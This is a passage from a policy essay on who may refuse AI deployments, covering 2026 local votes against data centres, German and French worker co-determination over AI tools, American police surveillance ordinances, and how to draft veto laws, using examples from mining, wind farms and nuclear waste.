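The number of full bans depends on the definition. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five outright bans in Ohio, while Bonatesta counts three, perhaps because Bonatesta treats bans with narrow exceptions as partial. Many of the partial bans apply to data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes use on average.

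The only result that did not go against data centres was in Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted on how the city should approve large projects, not on whether to have a data centre. The measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence before approval, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). These requirements are close to the consultation that the Aarhus Convention requires, and would not have given anyone a veto.

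Voters rejected the proposal by 325 to 105. The mayor, Blake Hankey, had argued that it would cover other businesses too and cost too much for a small city. Its supporters blamed a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). The proposal would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre for which the council had already rezoned 320 acres, so the result is weak evidence that Harwood's residents wanted a data centre.

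### Which projects stopped

Wilmington, Ohio, is one of the clearest cases of a local vote blocking a proposed data centre. The $6 billion project needed four parcels of land rezoned from rural residential to light industrial. Residents petitioned for a referendum in March, and in November about 80 per cent of voters rejected all four rezonings, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. The developer cannot build there unless the city rezones the land some other way. Earlier that year, voters in Augusta Township, Michigan, overturned a rezoning for a data centre.

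Monterey Park's ban covered at least one project that was nearly ready to build. MultiState reported that the measure was having a "chilling effect" on construction even before the vote, so developers may have begun changing their plans because they expected to lose.

In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 per cent of voters backed a charter amendment that bans data centres above 25 megawatts. According to Nissley (2026), in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*, this blocked the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data centre. It did not block a 250-megawatt data centre that the developer Prologis was already building in the city, which had changed its zoning in 2025 to allow the project.

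Prologis sued Trenton on 12 November, nine days after the vote. It argues that the amendment is unconstitutional and that the company's permits and spending give it a vested right to finish what the city had allowed (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026) reports that construction continued after the suit was filed. If Prologis wins on vested rights, the ban will apply only to later projects. In Sunbury, another Ohio city that adopted a 25-megawatt limit, officials were still working out in mid-November how the limit affected a planned Amazon facility (The Columbus Focal, 2026, *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo*).

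Port Washington's vote did not stop the campus that prompted it, because the new rule covers only future tax districts. A residents' group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, sued separately over the existing district, saying the city would pay the developer, Vantage, more than $458 million in tax reimbursements and interest over 18 years. The city replied that Vantage was covering the $175 million infrastructure cost upfront and that the only taxes involved were the company's own. A judge dismissed the suit in September (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*), and construction continued.

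The residents did keep their power over later incentives. In October the same judge dismissed a lawsuit by business groups against the voters' ordinance, though a higher court could still overturn the dismissal (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*). A spokesperson for the residents' group complained that residents had to raise thousands of dollars to defend a vote they had already won.

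Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, acted earlier in the process. In March 2026 the city council was considering an $8 billion plan by the developer Viridian Partners for 11 buildings on a former General Motors site, according to Ballotpedia News (2026). Voters decided in November that any project on the site costing more than $450 million needs their approval.

Other votes affected no existing project. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that some Ohio towns acted pre-emptively after seeing what had happened to their neighbours. In Perry, Ohio, more than 87 per cent of voters chose instead to require data centres that take tax incentives to post a bond backing their promises of local tax revenue.

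In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres by two to one and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta data centre a year earlier. Recalls give councillors in other towns a personal reason to take objections seriously, though a recall does not by itself cancel a permit.

### Keeping a question off the ballot

Trenton's residents filed a petition for the vote with 336 valid signatures in July 2026. The council rejected it in August because it required 820, or 10 per cent of the city's 8,197 registered voters. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled on 1 September that the petition needed only 128 signatures, or 10 per cent of the 1,277 people who had voted in the last municipal election, and that the council had a "mandatory constitutional duty" to put the question to voters, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election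 Ballot* (2026). The company building the data centre had joined the case on the council's side.

In Marana, Arizona, opponents submitted about 2,800 signatures against the rezoning of land for a 600-acre data centre campus. According to Ballotpedia, the town clerk rejected the petitions because they lacked legal descriptions of the properties. The organisers then asked to withdraw the petitions, but the clerk refused. One residents' group sued over the rejection, and a company behind the project sued to let the organisers withdraw.

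Councils have other ways to avoid a vote. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against a data centre ordinance they considered too weak. The council repealed it, which cancelled the vote, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at the next meeting. In Independence, Missouri, officials argued that the city's charter did not allow a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre, and a judge agreed that the ordinance could not be put to a referendum.

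Some petitions fail for better reasons. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. In Wilmington, a second proposal would have let private citizens sue data centres for breaking zoning rules. Ohio's Supreme Court kept it off the ballot because a zoning initiative could not include such a provision, according to Court News Ohio's *Proposed Data Center Regulations for Wilmington Will Not Be on November Ballot* (2026). To tell an evasion from an ordinary defeat, it helps to check whether officials applied a rule they had used before and whether residents could have corrected the petition's mistake in time.

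### Pre-emption by a higher government

A state can undo a town's vote by taking away the town's power to regulate. In November 2014 about 59 per cent of voters in Denton, Texas, chose to ban fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. The following May, Texas passed a law that stopped cities from banning it, and Denton repealed its ban within weeks.

Ohio's constitution gives its cities more protection than many have, but it does not protect local rules that conflict with general state laws. In 2015 the state's Supreme Court held that the city of Munroe Falls could not use its ordinances to block an oil and gas company that had a state permit. The ruling relied on a law giving the state sole authority over wells. A similar law on data centres could override the November bans, even those that voters wrote into city charters.

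The federal government could also intervene. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a national law to override many state laws on AI. Under the order, the proposed law should not override state rules on data centre infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. This exception helps towns, but Congress does not have to follow the order.

States can also tighten the rules. Campaigners in Ohio want a constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts statewide. They missed the July deadline for collecting 413,487 signatures and now hope for a vote in November 2027. The newly elected governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses on construction, according to Ruddock. Before relying on a local vote, residents and developers should therefore check what the state legislature has done since.

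### Projects that move next door

After the October ruling in Port Washington, the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce, one of the groups that had sued, predicted that investment "will go elsewhere". The association opposed the ordinance, but its forecast is plausible because a city's ban applies only within the city limits. The 600 acres that Trenton meant to annex are outside the city, so Trenton's ban does not prevent Amazon from asking another local authority for permission to build there.

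A company that can choose among several towns needs only one to agree. If it can try ten towns and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. It may not need a vote at all if it can find somewhere with few rules. Two of the November measures brought zoning to parts of Adams County, Ohio, outside any city. A developer might otherwise have gone there next.

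The calculation assumes that towns decide independently, but in 2026 they copied one another. Nine Ohio communities passed measures modelled on the proposed state ban. Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums on data centres before the November vote (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). As more towns adopt the same limit, it becomes harder for a developer to move nearby.

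Researchers could measure displacement by checking whether a developer that loses a vote soon asks for a similar amount of power elsewhere in the region. A withdrawal alone would not be enough evidence, because companies also drop sites when they can't get electricity or customers. A move is still a success for the town that refused, since it avoids the noise and the demand for water, but it may only transfer the harm to people in the region who were less able to organise.

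### Whether host communities should hold this power

A town meets several of the criteria for a veto described earlier, because it has an electoral roll, can decide as one body, and often has a council that gains tax revenue from approval. Consultation may also come too late to matter. Mike Swartz, who campaigned for Harwood's measure, said the speed of the existing project had left residents "blindsided".

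Fairness is another argument for a local vote. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour, and Black environmental activists have long demanded a say in whether polluting facilities get built near them. A citywide vote only partly meets this demand. A majority could still accept a data centre next to the city's poorest neighbourhood, and people just outside the city boundary would hear the fans but have no vote.

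The main argument against a local veto is that it lets a town refuse benefits meant for others. A large data centre may serve users throughout the country, but only Trenton's registered voters, about 8,000 people, could vote there. A few refusals would have little effect on users elsewhere. If most towns refuse, AI services may become slower or more expensive for everyone, including hospitals and researchers.

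However, the wider public may agree with the towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell cites, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. The poll shows that opposition extends well beyond a few host communities, although poll respondents may not have considered what they would give up.

Local votes can also block projects that residents never meant to stop. Port Washington's rule applies to every tax district above $10 million, whether for a data centre or housing. Its opponents reasonably object that another public vote adds delay and uncertainty to projects nobody finds dangerous.

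Requiring voters to approve each large project is easier to defend than a general ban. In Janesville, Viridian can offer quieter cooling, a financial guarantee or a smaller campus, and voters can decide whether to accept. If a city's charter bans data centres, residents would have to amend it again to accept even an offer that most of them liked. A ban makes more sense where any large data centre would threaten something irreplaceable, such as the only source of drinking water, or where residents have good reason to think officials would undermine each separate vote.

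Timing matters as much as the type of vote. Prologis has a fair complaint if it spent heavily under valid permits before the rules changed. Trenton's residents have one too, because the city issued those permits without asking them. A vote before the first binding approval would have been better for both.

### The building and the models inside it

The measures in these votes regulate land, electricity, water and public money, but not what anyone may do with AI. Even if Port Washington's voters had been able to refuse the campus, OpenAI could have trained the same model in another state. Approving the campus would have given them no say over how anyone used the model.

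This also limits what a developer can claim from winning a vote. Residents who accept a data centre in return for tax revenue have agreed to live near the building, but they have not consented on behalf of the people affected by the systems running there, most of whom live elsewhere.

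## Approval rights over AI in workplaces, policing and public services

A few groups can refuse the software itself, while residents who vote on a data centre decide only about the building. German employers need the agreement of elected staff representatives before they introduce most programs that could monitor employees. Police in some American cities need the city council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. Families that a public agency scores with an algorithm may have no such protection.

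### How a German works council can refuse

A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them in dealings with management. Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This means the employer cannot introduce or use such a device without the council's agreement.

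The Federal Labour Court requires only that a device is suitable for monitoring employees, as Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* explains. The Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation of the Act uses the narrower phrase "designed to monitor". Courts have applied the suitability test to an Outlook calendar and an Excel spreadsheet, according to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms. Most AI tools keep some record of who used them and when, so the right covers many programs that employers bought for other purposes.

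If a call centre wants software that monitors every call and scores each employee for friendliness, and the works council refuses, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides choose an independent chair. If they cannot agree on a chair, a labour court appoints one. The chair votes only if the members tie, in a second vote held after further discussion.

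In a bitter dispute, the committee's chair has the deciding vote. If the employer wants individual scores, the works council wants none, and both expect the chair to favour scores for whole teams, they may as well agree on team scores themselves. If they don't agree, the committee's decision takes the place of an agreement. Either side then has two weeks to argue in a labour court that the committee exceeded its powers. The works council may not call a strike, but the employer pays for the committee, so the council does not have to give in for lack of money.

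CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for human resources executives, describes this power as "a veto, not just a voice". That is accurate from the side of employers, who cannot go ahead alone. But the committee can approve the software over the works council's objection, so the power is a consent requirement with an override. It still constrains employers a good deal, because they don't control the committee. Austria comes closer to a veto. According to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023), an employer there may not use a monitoring system that affects human dignity without the works council's consent.

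Section 80(3) also gives works councils the right to call in outside experts when necessary, and the Act automatically treats an expert as necessary when a works council has to assess AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the details. Indigenous peoples need similar independent advice in a consent process, but for works councils the law already provides for it.

The right to refuse does not cover every use of AI at work. If a program takes over half of the employees' tasks but records nothing about them, section 90 requires the employer only to inform and consult the works council. The employer does need the council's approval for guidelines on hiring, transfers and dismissals, even if it used AI to draft them. But the Hesse Regional Labour Court held in December 2024, in a dispute about a new personnel system, that works councils have no enforceable right of co-determination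 over data protection (Simmons & Simmons, *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law*). The ruling matters because employers and works councils usually argue about data protection, according to *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025) by the law firm GÖRG, which complains that such negotiations typically take months.

The right also belongs only to employees. A bank might need its works council's agreement to use an AI program for loan decisions, because the program logs what each clerk does. The works council could then hold up the program over the clerks' data, but people whose loan applications the program rejects would have no say.

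### ChatGPT in Hamburg

In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court ruled on a case in which the right did not apply. A global medical technology manufacturer had allowed its employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools at work. Employees did so voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The works council sought a temporary injunction to stop employees from using the tools and to make the company remove its AI guidelines from the intranet.

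The court refused. According to Bird & Bird's *Erstes Urteil zu Rechten des Betriebsrats bei Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz*, it saw no risk that the company could monitor employees through ChatGPT, because they used it only through a web browser and the company had no access to their accounts. The company could have looked at their browser histories, but it already had an agreement with the works council about browsers.

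The ruling is narrower than it may seem. The company would have needed the works council's agreement if it had installed the tool on its own devices, because it could then have seen who used it, when and how often, according to Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024). An employer that sets clear rules for how staff use AI may also need agreement under a different part of section 87, on employees' conduct, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026).

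The case shows how an employer can avoid the right without breaking the law. The company got some of the benefits of ChatGPT by letting employees use their own accounts. The employer could not monitor them, which is what section 87(1) no. 6 guards against, but they paid for the tool themselves and sent their questions to an outside company. The works council could not make management negotiate about who paid or where the questions went.

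### Systems that employees stopped or changed

French staff representatives have had more success in court since then, although their right is weaker. A French employer must consult its social and economic committee, which represents the staff, before it introduces important new technology. The committee cannot veto the technology, but judges have ordered companies to stop using AI tools until they have properly consulted the committee.

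In one French case, management thought it only had to inform the works council (CSE) about its new AI tools. The council sued in June 2024, and the company started a consultation that September, according to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended the tools until the consultation was over. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* reports that a court in Créteil made a similar order against a press group in July. The group had to switch off all its generative AI tools or pay €1,000 a day, according to SNJ, a journalists' union.

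A lawsuit can lead an employer to suspend a program before the court rules. In September 2025 the staff committee at CS Group France asked for a consultation, an expert and a pause in introducing two personnel programs. It sued in November, and the company suspended both programs pending the ruling, according to the court decision published by the union federation CFDT (2026).

These cases are good evidence of delay, but not of lasting change, because an employer can switch the tools back on after the consultation. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* estimates the delay at one or two months if the committee appoints an expert. Judges do not always order a delay. In February 2026 a Paris court held that an employer did not have to consult its committee about Microsoft's Copilot 365 because the project was not important enough, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est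 pas un projet important*.

In Norway, a telecommunications company introduced AI software that increased surveillance of its call centre staff, and a system that recorded their screens. When talks with management failed, a union went to the national data protection authority, which ruled that the monitoring was unlawful. Greco (2023), in *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers*, reports that this brought management back to the negotiating table. The union had no power to refuse the system. But the data protection law covered every worker in the country, including those without a union, whereas German co-determination protects only people whose workplace has a works council.

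The German telecommunications company Deutsche Telekom has gone further by agreeing on rules for future systems. Its management and group works council signed an "AI Manifesto" in October 2022, and the works council developed a scale with five levels of risk. Systems at the lowest level need no special rules. Those at the third and fourth levels need advance approval, and some are banned. The top level covers systems that could monitor employees' behaviour or performance and affect their pay. Management cannot introduce these without the works council's consent, but the council may agree if an evaluation rules out such monitoring, which gives management a reason to remove the monitoring functions before it asks.

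*Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement in detail but does not name a system that the works council rejected. It relies on company agreements and on interviews with works council members, who have an interest in presenting the arrangement as a success. Deutsche Telekom is also unusual because nearly 80 per cent of its staff belong to a union and the German state still owned almost a third of it in 2022.

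Most works councils have less influence. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 440 German workplaces with works councils, 233 of which gave interviews.

| What works councils reported | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Management regularly involves them when it introduces new technology | 53% |
| Management regularly involves them when it plans new technology | 35% |
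| They have used their right to an outside expert on AI | 17% |
| They disagree with management about what counts as AI | 28% |

The last two figures may be connected. If a system is AI, the works council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense without having to show that it needs one, so employers have a reason to call the system something else. The number of workplaces with a specific agreement on AI rose from four in 2024 to 31 in 2025, which suggests that works councils are starting to use their power. Many of the systems probably need their agreement, but almost half still say that management does not regularly involve them, and a legal right to refuse is of little use if they learn about a system only after it is running.

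### Who can say no to police surveillance

American surveillance ordinances are meant to prevent this by requiring approval before the police acquire a technology. Many follow Community Control Over Police Surveillance, a model that civil liberties organisations have promoted. By 2021, 25 jurisdictions had passed some version of it, according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026).

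The police must present the technology at a public hearing before the city council votes on it. In Oakland, California, a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers reviews the proposal first. The council may approve it only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil rights are protected.

Despite its name, the model gives the community consultation rather than a veto. Residents can speak, and in Oakland the commission can recommend a refusal, but only elected councillors can impose one. This is stronger consultation than London's passengers have, because the police cannot make the final decision and councillors have to face voters. But councillors answer to all voters, many of whom may want more surveillance of a neighbourhood they don't live in.

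### Participation records in three American cases

Pandey and Saxena wanted to know why public agencies so often document what people say and then deploy a system largely unchanged. They studied 22 documents, including contracts, policies, evaluations and ordinances, on three deployments. Eight were about Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seven about Detroit and seven about Oakland.

Both authors coded every document. They noted whether it quoted residents, summarised what they said or left them out, and how prominent the public's views were. They also noted the words used to describe residents' contribution and how officials justified their decisions. Finally, they looked for claims that residents had made elsewhere but that were missing from the official version.

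Since August 2016, Allegheny County has used an algorithm called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score families when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect to its hotline. The county said community engagement had been a priority and that it had held six meetings about the project. But the outside participants it listed were professionals, such as service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents mentions the families as participants.

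At the meetings, people asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, and the presenters replied that it used only data the county already had. Some families had a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that considered or rejected this objection. The county's ethical reviewers found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool available, which made it hard to question whether the county should score families at all.

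Professionals were of some use as representatives. According to another study that Pandey and Saxena cite, the algorithm alone produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in the rate at which cases went forward, and staff reduced this to 9 per cent by using their own judgement. But staff who correct scores in this way still accept that cases should be scored.

Detroit police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval, according to Pandey and Saxena. Civil rights groups organised against it, and in September 2020 the council heard comments from residents before voting on whether to extend the contract. Tawana Petty, an activist, pointed out that Detroit was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate countered that crime victims wanted every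 available tool. The council extended the contract.

Detroit passed its own surveillance ordinance in 2021. New surveillance technology now needs a public hearing and a council vote, but the police can continue or expand surveillance without that approval in "exigent circumstances", or emergencies. The police decide what counts as an emergency, and the approval process then moves to a closed session. Petty, who had campaigned for years and described being "beyond exhausted", warned that the police could use repeated extensions to get around the rules.

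Oakland's residents won their commission in 2016 after a campaign against a surveillance centre at the city's port. The law later required the commission's review before a council vote. But its volunteer members had no full-time staff and depended on city departments for information. In 2021 the campaign group Secure Justice sued, alleging that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested.

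Pandey and Saxena regard Oakland as a partial success and attribute this to four conditions: the law allowed a refusal before any particular consultation began, the reviewing body was independent of the police, the police had to justify the technology, and they had to report on it every year. These conditions are sensible, and the study shows that Oakland had better rules than the other two places. But it does not describe any technology that Oakland refused or changed because of these rules, so it does not show how much difference they made.

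### Do records filter out demands not to deploy?

Pandey and Saxena blame record-keeping for much of the problem. An agency can prove that it consulted people only by pointing to its records, and it usually decides in advance what to record, such as attendance, common concerns and suggested improvements. If a parent asks the county to delete old data, an official can record this as a suggestion. If the parent says that the county should not score families at all, the official may have nowhere to record it. The agency's records then list suggested improvements to a system that some people did not want. They call this the "legibility trap".

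Allegheny fits this explanation best, but the evidence has a gap. Pandey and Saxena say they included one document from the community for each case, yet their list contains none for Allegheny. They know about the families' objection from separate research published in 2019, three years after the tool's launch. Vaithianathan, who co-wrote that research, was also the lead author of a report on developing the tool. At least one person behind the tool therefore knew of the criticism, even though it did not appear in the county's documents.

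Detroit fits less well. Pandey and Saxena say officials recorded opposition to renewing the city's facial recognition contract, which amounts to a demand that the city stop using the technology. Councillors heard this demand and voted against it. The paper's narrower point is that councillors treated Petty's argument about racism as one more preference to weigh against the wishes of crime victims. But Pandey and Saxena base this claim on a local radio station's report of the meeting, not on the minutes, and the report may have left out a councillor's reply to Petty.

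Other procedures record refusals without difficulty. A ballot paper reduces people's views to a single mark, but voters in Wilmington, Ohio, used theirs to block a data centre. German works agreements are also written records, and employers have to follow them. Both kinds of record have legal consequences. Officials who want a system and have the power to approve it can ignore an objection whether or not they write it down.

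Documents alone cannot settle why a demand to drop the system is missing from the file. The official may have had no category for it, left it out deliberately, or never heard it, and the file may look the same in each case. Researchers could learn more by comparing agencies that have similar powers but use different forms. If agencies that have to record demands not to deploy also drop more systems, the form probably matters.

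The choice of cases also limits the conclusions. Pandey and Saxena chose three places to illustrate different versions of the problem, so we cannot infer from their study how common it is. Oakland had all four of the favourable conditions, so nobody can tell which mattered most. They say their argument would be refuted by a single case in which a good design process made an agency accountable without any outside legal authority, and they found none in the research they reviewed. This supports their view that the public needs legal power, but it is not evidence that record-keeping defeats people who lack that power.

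I would therefore keep the practical part of their argument and drop the stronger claim about the cause.

### Signs of an empty process

Outsiders can often tell from public documents that a process had little chance of constraining anyone. They need the contract, the list of participants, the official summary of comments and, if there is one, the ordinance.

| Sign | What to check | Example | When it may be harmless |
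|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies | Whether the people the system acts on took part, and who chose their representatives | Professionals spoke for families in Allegheny | The affected people elected the representatives |
| Late timing | Whether the first hearing came before the contract | Detroit's police signed in 2017, and the council voted on an extension in 2020 | The authority can still cancel cheaply |
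| Emergency exemptions | Who defines an emergency, and when the permission ends | Detroit's police define it themselves | Permission ends quickly, and a public review follows |
| Missing records of refusal | Whether objections in the press or in open letters also appear in the official summary | Allegheny's documents omit the objection about poverty | Nobody asked the authority to drop the system |
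| No staff for the reviewing body | Its budget, its employees and how many of its requests went unanswered | Oakland's commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff | It reviews only one or two simple systems a year |

Timing is the easiest sign to check, because it takes only two dates. It is also one of the most informative, since an authority that has paid for a system and trained its staff has strong reasons to keep it. Proxies are harder to identify. If a welfare office says it consulted "the community" about a fraud-scoring system, an outsider should ask how many participants were receiving benefits. A charity's director may speak well for claimants but will not lose income if the system makes a mistake.

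An outsider looking for missing refusals has to search beyond the official file. Local newspapers, recordings of meetings and campaigners' letters may show that people asked the authority not to deploy the system. If they do, but the official summary mentions only "concerns about privacy", someone has turned a refusal into a request for better safeguards. This is worth checking even if Pandey and Saxena are wrong about why it happens, because councillors who read only the summary will not know that anyone wanted them to vote no.

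An emergency exemption is hard to judge from its wording alone. Police may have a good reason to borrow a drone during a flood without waiting for a hearing, but if they still have it a year later, the exemption has become a way around the vote. The best evidence is therefore a list of each time police used the exemption and for how long. If police don't have to publish that list, residents cannot tell whether the exemption is rarely used or has become the normal way to buy equipment.

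An agency could also avoid all five signs and still ignore everyone. It might invite claimants early, record their refusals accurately, pay for a well-staffed commission and then approve the system anyway. The signs are therefore better for identifying an empty process than for proving that a process worked. To prove that it worked, an outsider still has to find something the agency stopped, changed, delayed or paid for.

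## Writing a veto into law

Detroit's emergency exemption and Germany's rule on monitoring devices each depend on a few words of legal text, and so will any veto over an AI system. Once legislators decide that a deployment meets the criteria for a veto, they must specify what triggers it, who votes, how many people must refuse and who can overrule them. Australia, Sweden and the United States have answered these questions differently in laws on mining, wind farms and nuclear waste.

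### Three laws that let people refuse

In Australia's Northern Territory, a company needs consent to explore for minerals on Aboriginal land. The traditional owners, who hold the land under Aboriginal custom, decide as a group, and a public body called a land council gives the formal answer. In 2005–06 the Central Land Council consented to 35 applications and refused 15, and companies withdrew another 18. These figures are old, but they show that owners who can refuse often agree.

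A Swedish wind farm cannot get an environmental permit unless the municipality approves it. *Kommunala vetot landbaserad vindkraft* (Westander and Kaufmann, 2026) counts the results for onshore projects.

| | 2025 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects stopped at any stage | 43 of 46 (93%) | 119 of 157 (76%) |
| Filed applications refused | 18 of 21 (86%) | 58 of 96 (60%) |

The wind industry commissioned this count and has an interest in showing that the veto is an obstacle. The first row includes projects that developers dropped after an early "no" from local politicians. The second row is firmer evidence because it covers only filed applications.

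Swedish municipalities can also refuse nuclear facilities. The main exception is storage of nuclear waste, which the government may approve despite a refusal if the national need is pressing and there is no better site.

In the United States, the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 let governors veto nuclear waste sites in their states, but Congress could override a veto by a simple majority in each house. Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, vetoed a site at Yucca Mountain on 8 April 2002. The House of Representatives voted 306 to 117 for the site a month later (PBS, 2002). The Senate followed in July by 60 to 39, according to Physics Today's *Senate Approves Yucca Mountain, but Nevada Continues to Fight* (2002).

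| | Northern Territory | Swedish wind farms | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Traditional owners, through a land council | The municipality | The governor |
| When | Before exploration | Until the permit is final | After the president chooses the site |
| If they give no answer | The application lapses | No permit | The project continues |
| How long a refusal lasts | Five years, unless the owners reconsider | No fixed period | Until Congress overrides it |
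| Who can override it | The national government, unless either house of parliament objects | The national government | Congress, by simple majority |

Strictly, the Australian and Swedish laws are consent requirements, because a project needs a "yes". Only Nevada's governor had to act to stop one.

### What triggers the vote

Mines and wind farms already need permits, so a legislature can make the permit depend on consent. Software often needs no permit, so the law has to create one. Suppose a city's police want to add facial recognition to its street cameras. If only a purchase triggers the veto, they can avoid it by accepting a free trial, borrowing another force's system or switching on a feature in software they already own. The veto should therefore cover the use of software to identify people by their faces in public places, whoever owns the software. Any emergency exemption needs a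 short time limit that the police cannot extend themselves.

The vote should come before the city signs a contract. Nevada's 2002 veto came too late. The government had already spent 12 years and $6.8 billion studying Yucca Mountain, and Congress had told it in 1987 to stop considering other sites. Accepting the veto would have left the country without a site for its most dangerous waste, which gave Congress a strong reason to override it.

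A very early vote also has a drawback. The owners in the Northern Territory have to make their main decision, which the Central Land Council's *Making mining agreements* calls "a weighty one", before anyone knows what is in the ground. They can refuse exploration, but not the mine that may follow. If they and the company cannot agree on terms for the mine, an arbitrator sets them, and a minister can sign for a land council that refuses. This rule protects a company that has spent years finding ore.

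Swedish municipalities can wait for more information before deciding, and they can withdraw their approval until the permit is final, even during an appeal. A developer may therefore lose a project after years of work. In 2021, an official inquiry proposed that municipalities answer early and be bound by their answer. Valle (2026) reports in *Uklart når kommunene skal kunne si nei til vindkraft* that the Norwegian government wants municipalities to have a body of evidence before they decide on wind farms, which could make an early refusal difficult.

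Software makes this choice easier because a city can test it before installing anything. The police could run the system on recorded footage of volunteers, publish the error rates, and then ask for a vote. If residents approve a street trial, they should vote again before the police make the system permanent.

### Who votes

A land council in the Northern Territory must consult the traditional owners, as far as practicable, before it consents or refuses, which prevents its staff from deciding for them. Swedish councillors can refuse a wind farm without asking its neighbours, and in Nevada one governor decided for the whole state. Elected officials can respond quickly, but they may have different interests from the people nearest the project.

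A ballot of the city's electors is the obvious way to decide on the cameras. The electoral roll is convenient, but it leaves out children, commuters and many foreign residents, who also walk past the cameras. The law could give some of them a vote, and an assembly could help draft conditions that protect the rest.

If all the cameras are in three districts with 6,000 of the city's 60,000 electors, the electors there cannot win a citywide vote on their own, even if they all vote to refuse. The law should therefore give those districts a separate vote.

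### How many people must refuse

Suppose 30 per cent of the 60,000 electors, or 18,000 people, take part in the ballot, and 55 per cent of them refuse the cameras. Under a simple majority rule, those 9,900 people, who are 16.5 per cent of the electorate, decide for the city, and the police cannot use the system. If the law also requires refusals from at least 25 per cent of the electorate, or 15,000 people, the police can use it.

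Under the simple majority rule, a small but determined group may block something that most people want. We cannot know from the ballot whether this has happened, because 42,000 people did not vote. If 53 per cent of them favour the cameras, so does a majority of the whole electorate, but if only 47 per cent do, most electors are opposed and the ballot gave the right result.

The 25 per cent rule has the opposite problem, because low turnout makes it harder to refuse. If 80 per cent of the 18,000 voters had refused, their 14,400 refusals would still have been too few to stop the cameras.

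| Turnout | Votes cast | Share of voters who must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12,000 | Refusal is impossible |
| 30% | 18,000 | 83% |
| 40% | 24,000 | 63% |
| 50% | 30,000 | Just over 50% |

Turnout may be low because people work long hours, distrust the city or have not heard about the vote, rather than because they don't care. The police could benefit from a badly publicised ballot, so they should not run it or choose its date.

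Some laws instead require a minimum turnout, which can reward a deployment's supporters for staying at home. Suppose a refusal counts only if at least 40 per cent of electors, or 24,000, vote. If 16,000 people refuse and 9,000 approve, turnout is 25,000 and the refusal stands. But if 2,000 of the supporters stay at home, turnout falls to 23,000 and the cameras go ahead. Requiring a minimum number of refusals avoids this, because supporters cannot reduce the number of refusals by abstaining.

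A lower minimum of 15 per cent, or 9,000 refusals, would be better for this city. It would let the 9,900 refusals block the cameras but prevent a few hundred people from doing so in a ballot with very low turnout. It makes little sense to grant a veto because the possible harm is severe and then make it almost impossible to use. If the harm is so mild that a 25 per cent minimum seems right, the city probably needs a good consultation instead.

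### What silence means

The way the law treats people who do not vote can reverse the result. Suppose the law allows the cameras only if 25 per cent of electors, or 15,000 people, approve them. The same ballot then blocks the cameras, because only 8,100 people approved. The cameras go ahead if the 25 per cent minimum applies to refusals instead.

Not responding should count as a "no" when a system could do serious harm, because the police have the staff and money to seek support. It can count as a "yes" for a less harmful system, provided everyone got a notice and had time to respond.

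The Northern Territory's law usefully treats a failure to answer differently from a refusal. Owners have about two years to decide, according to the Central Land Council's *The Aboriginal Land Rights Act*, and the company can agree to extend this. If they don't answer, the application lapses, but the company can apply again. If they refuse, nobody can apply to look for the same type of resource there for five years. A company therefore has a reason to extend the talks when it expects a refusal.

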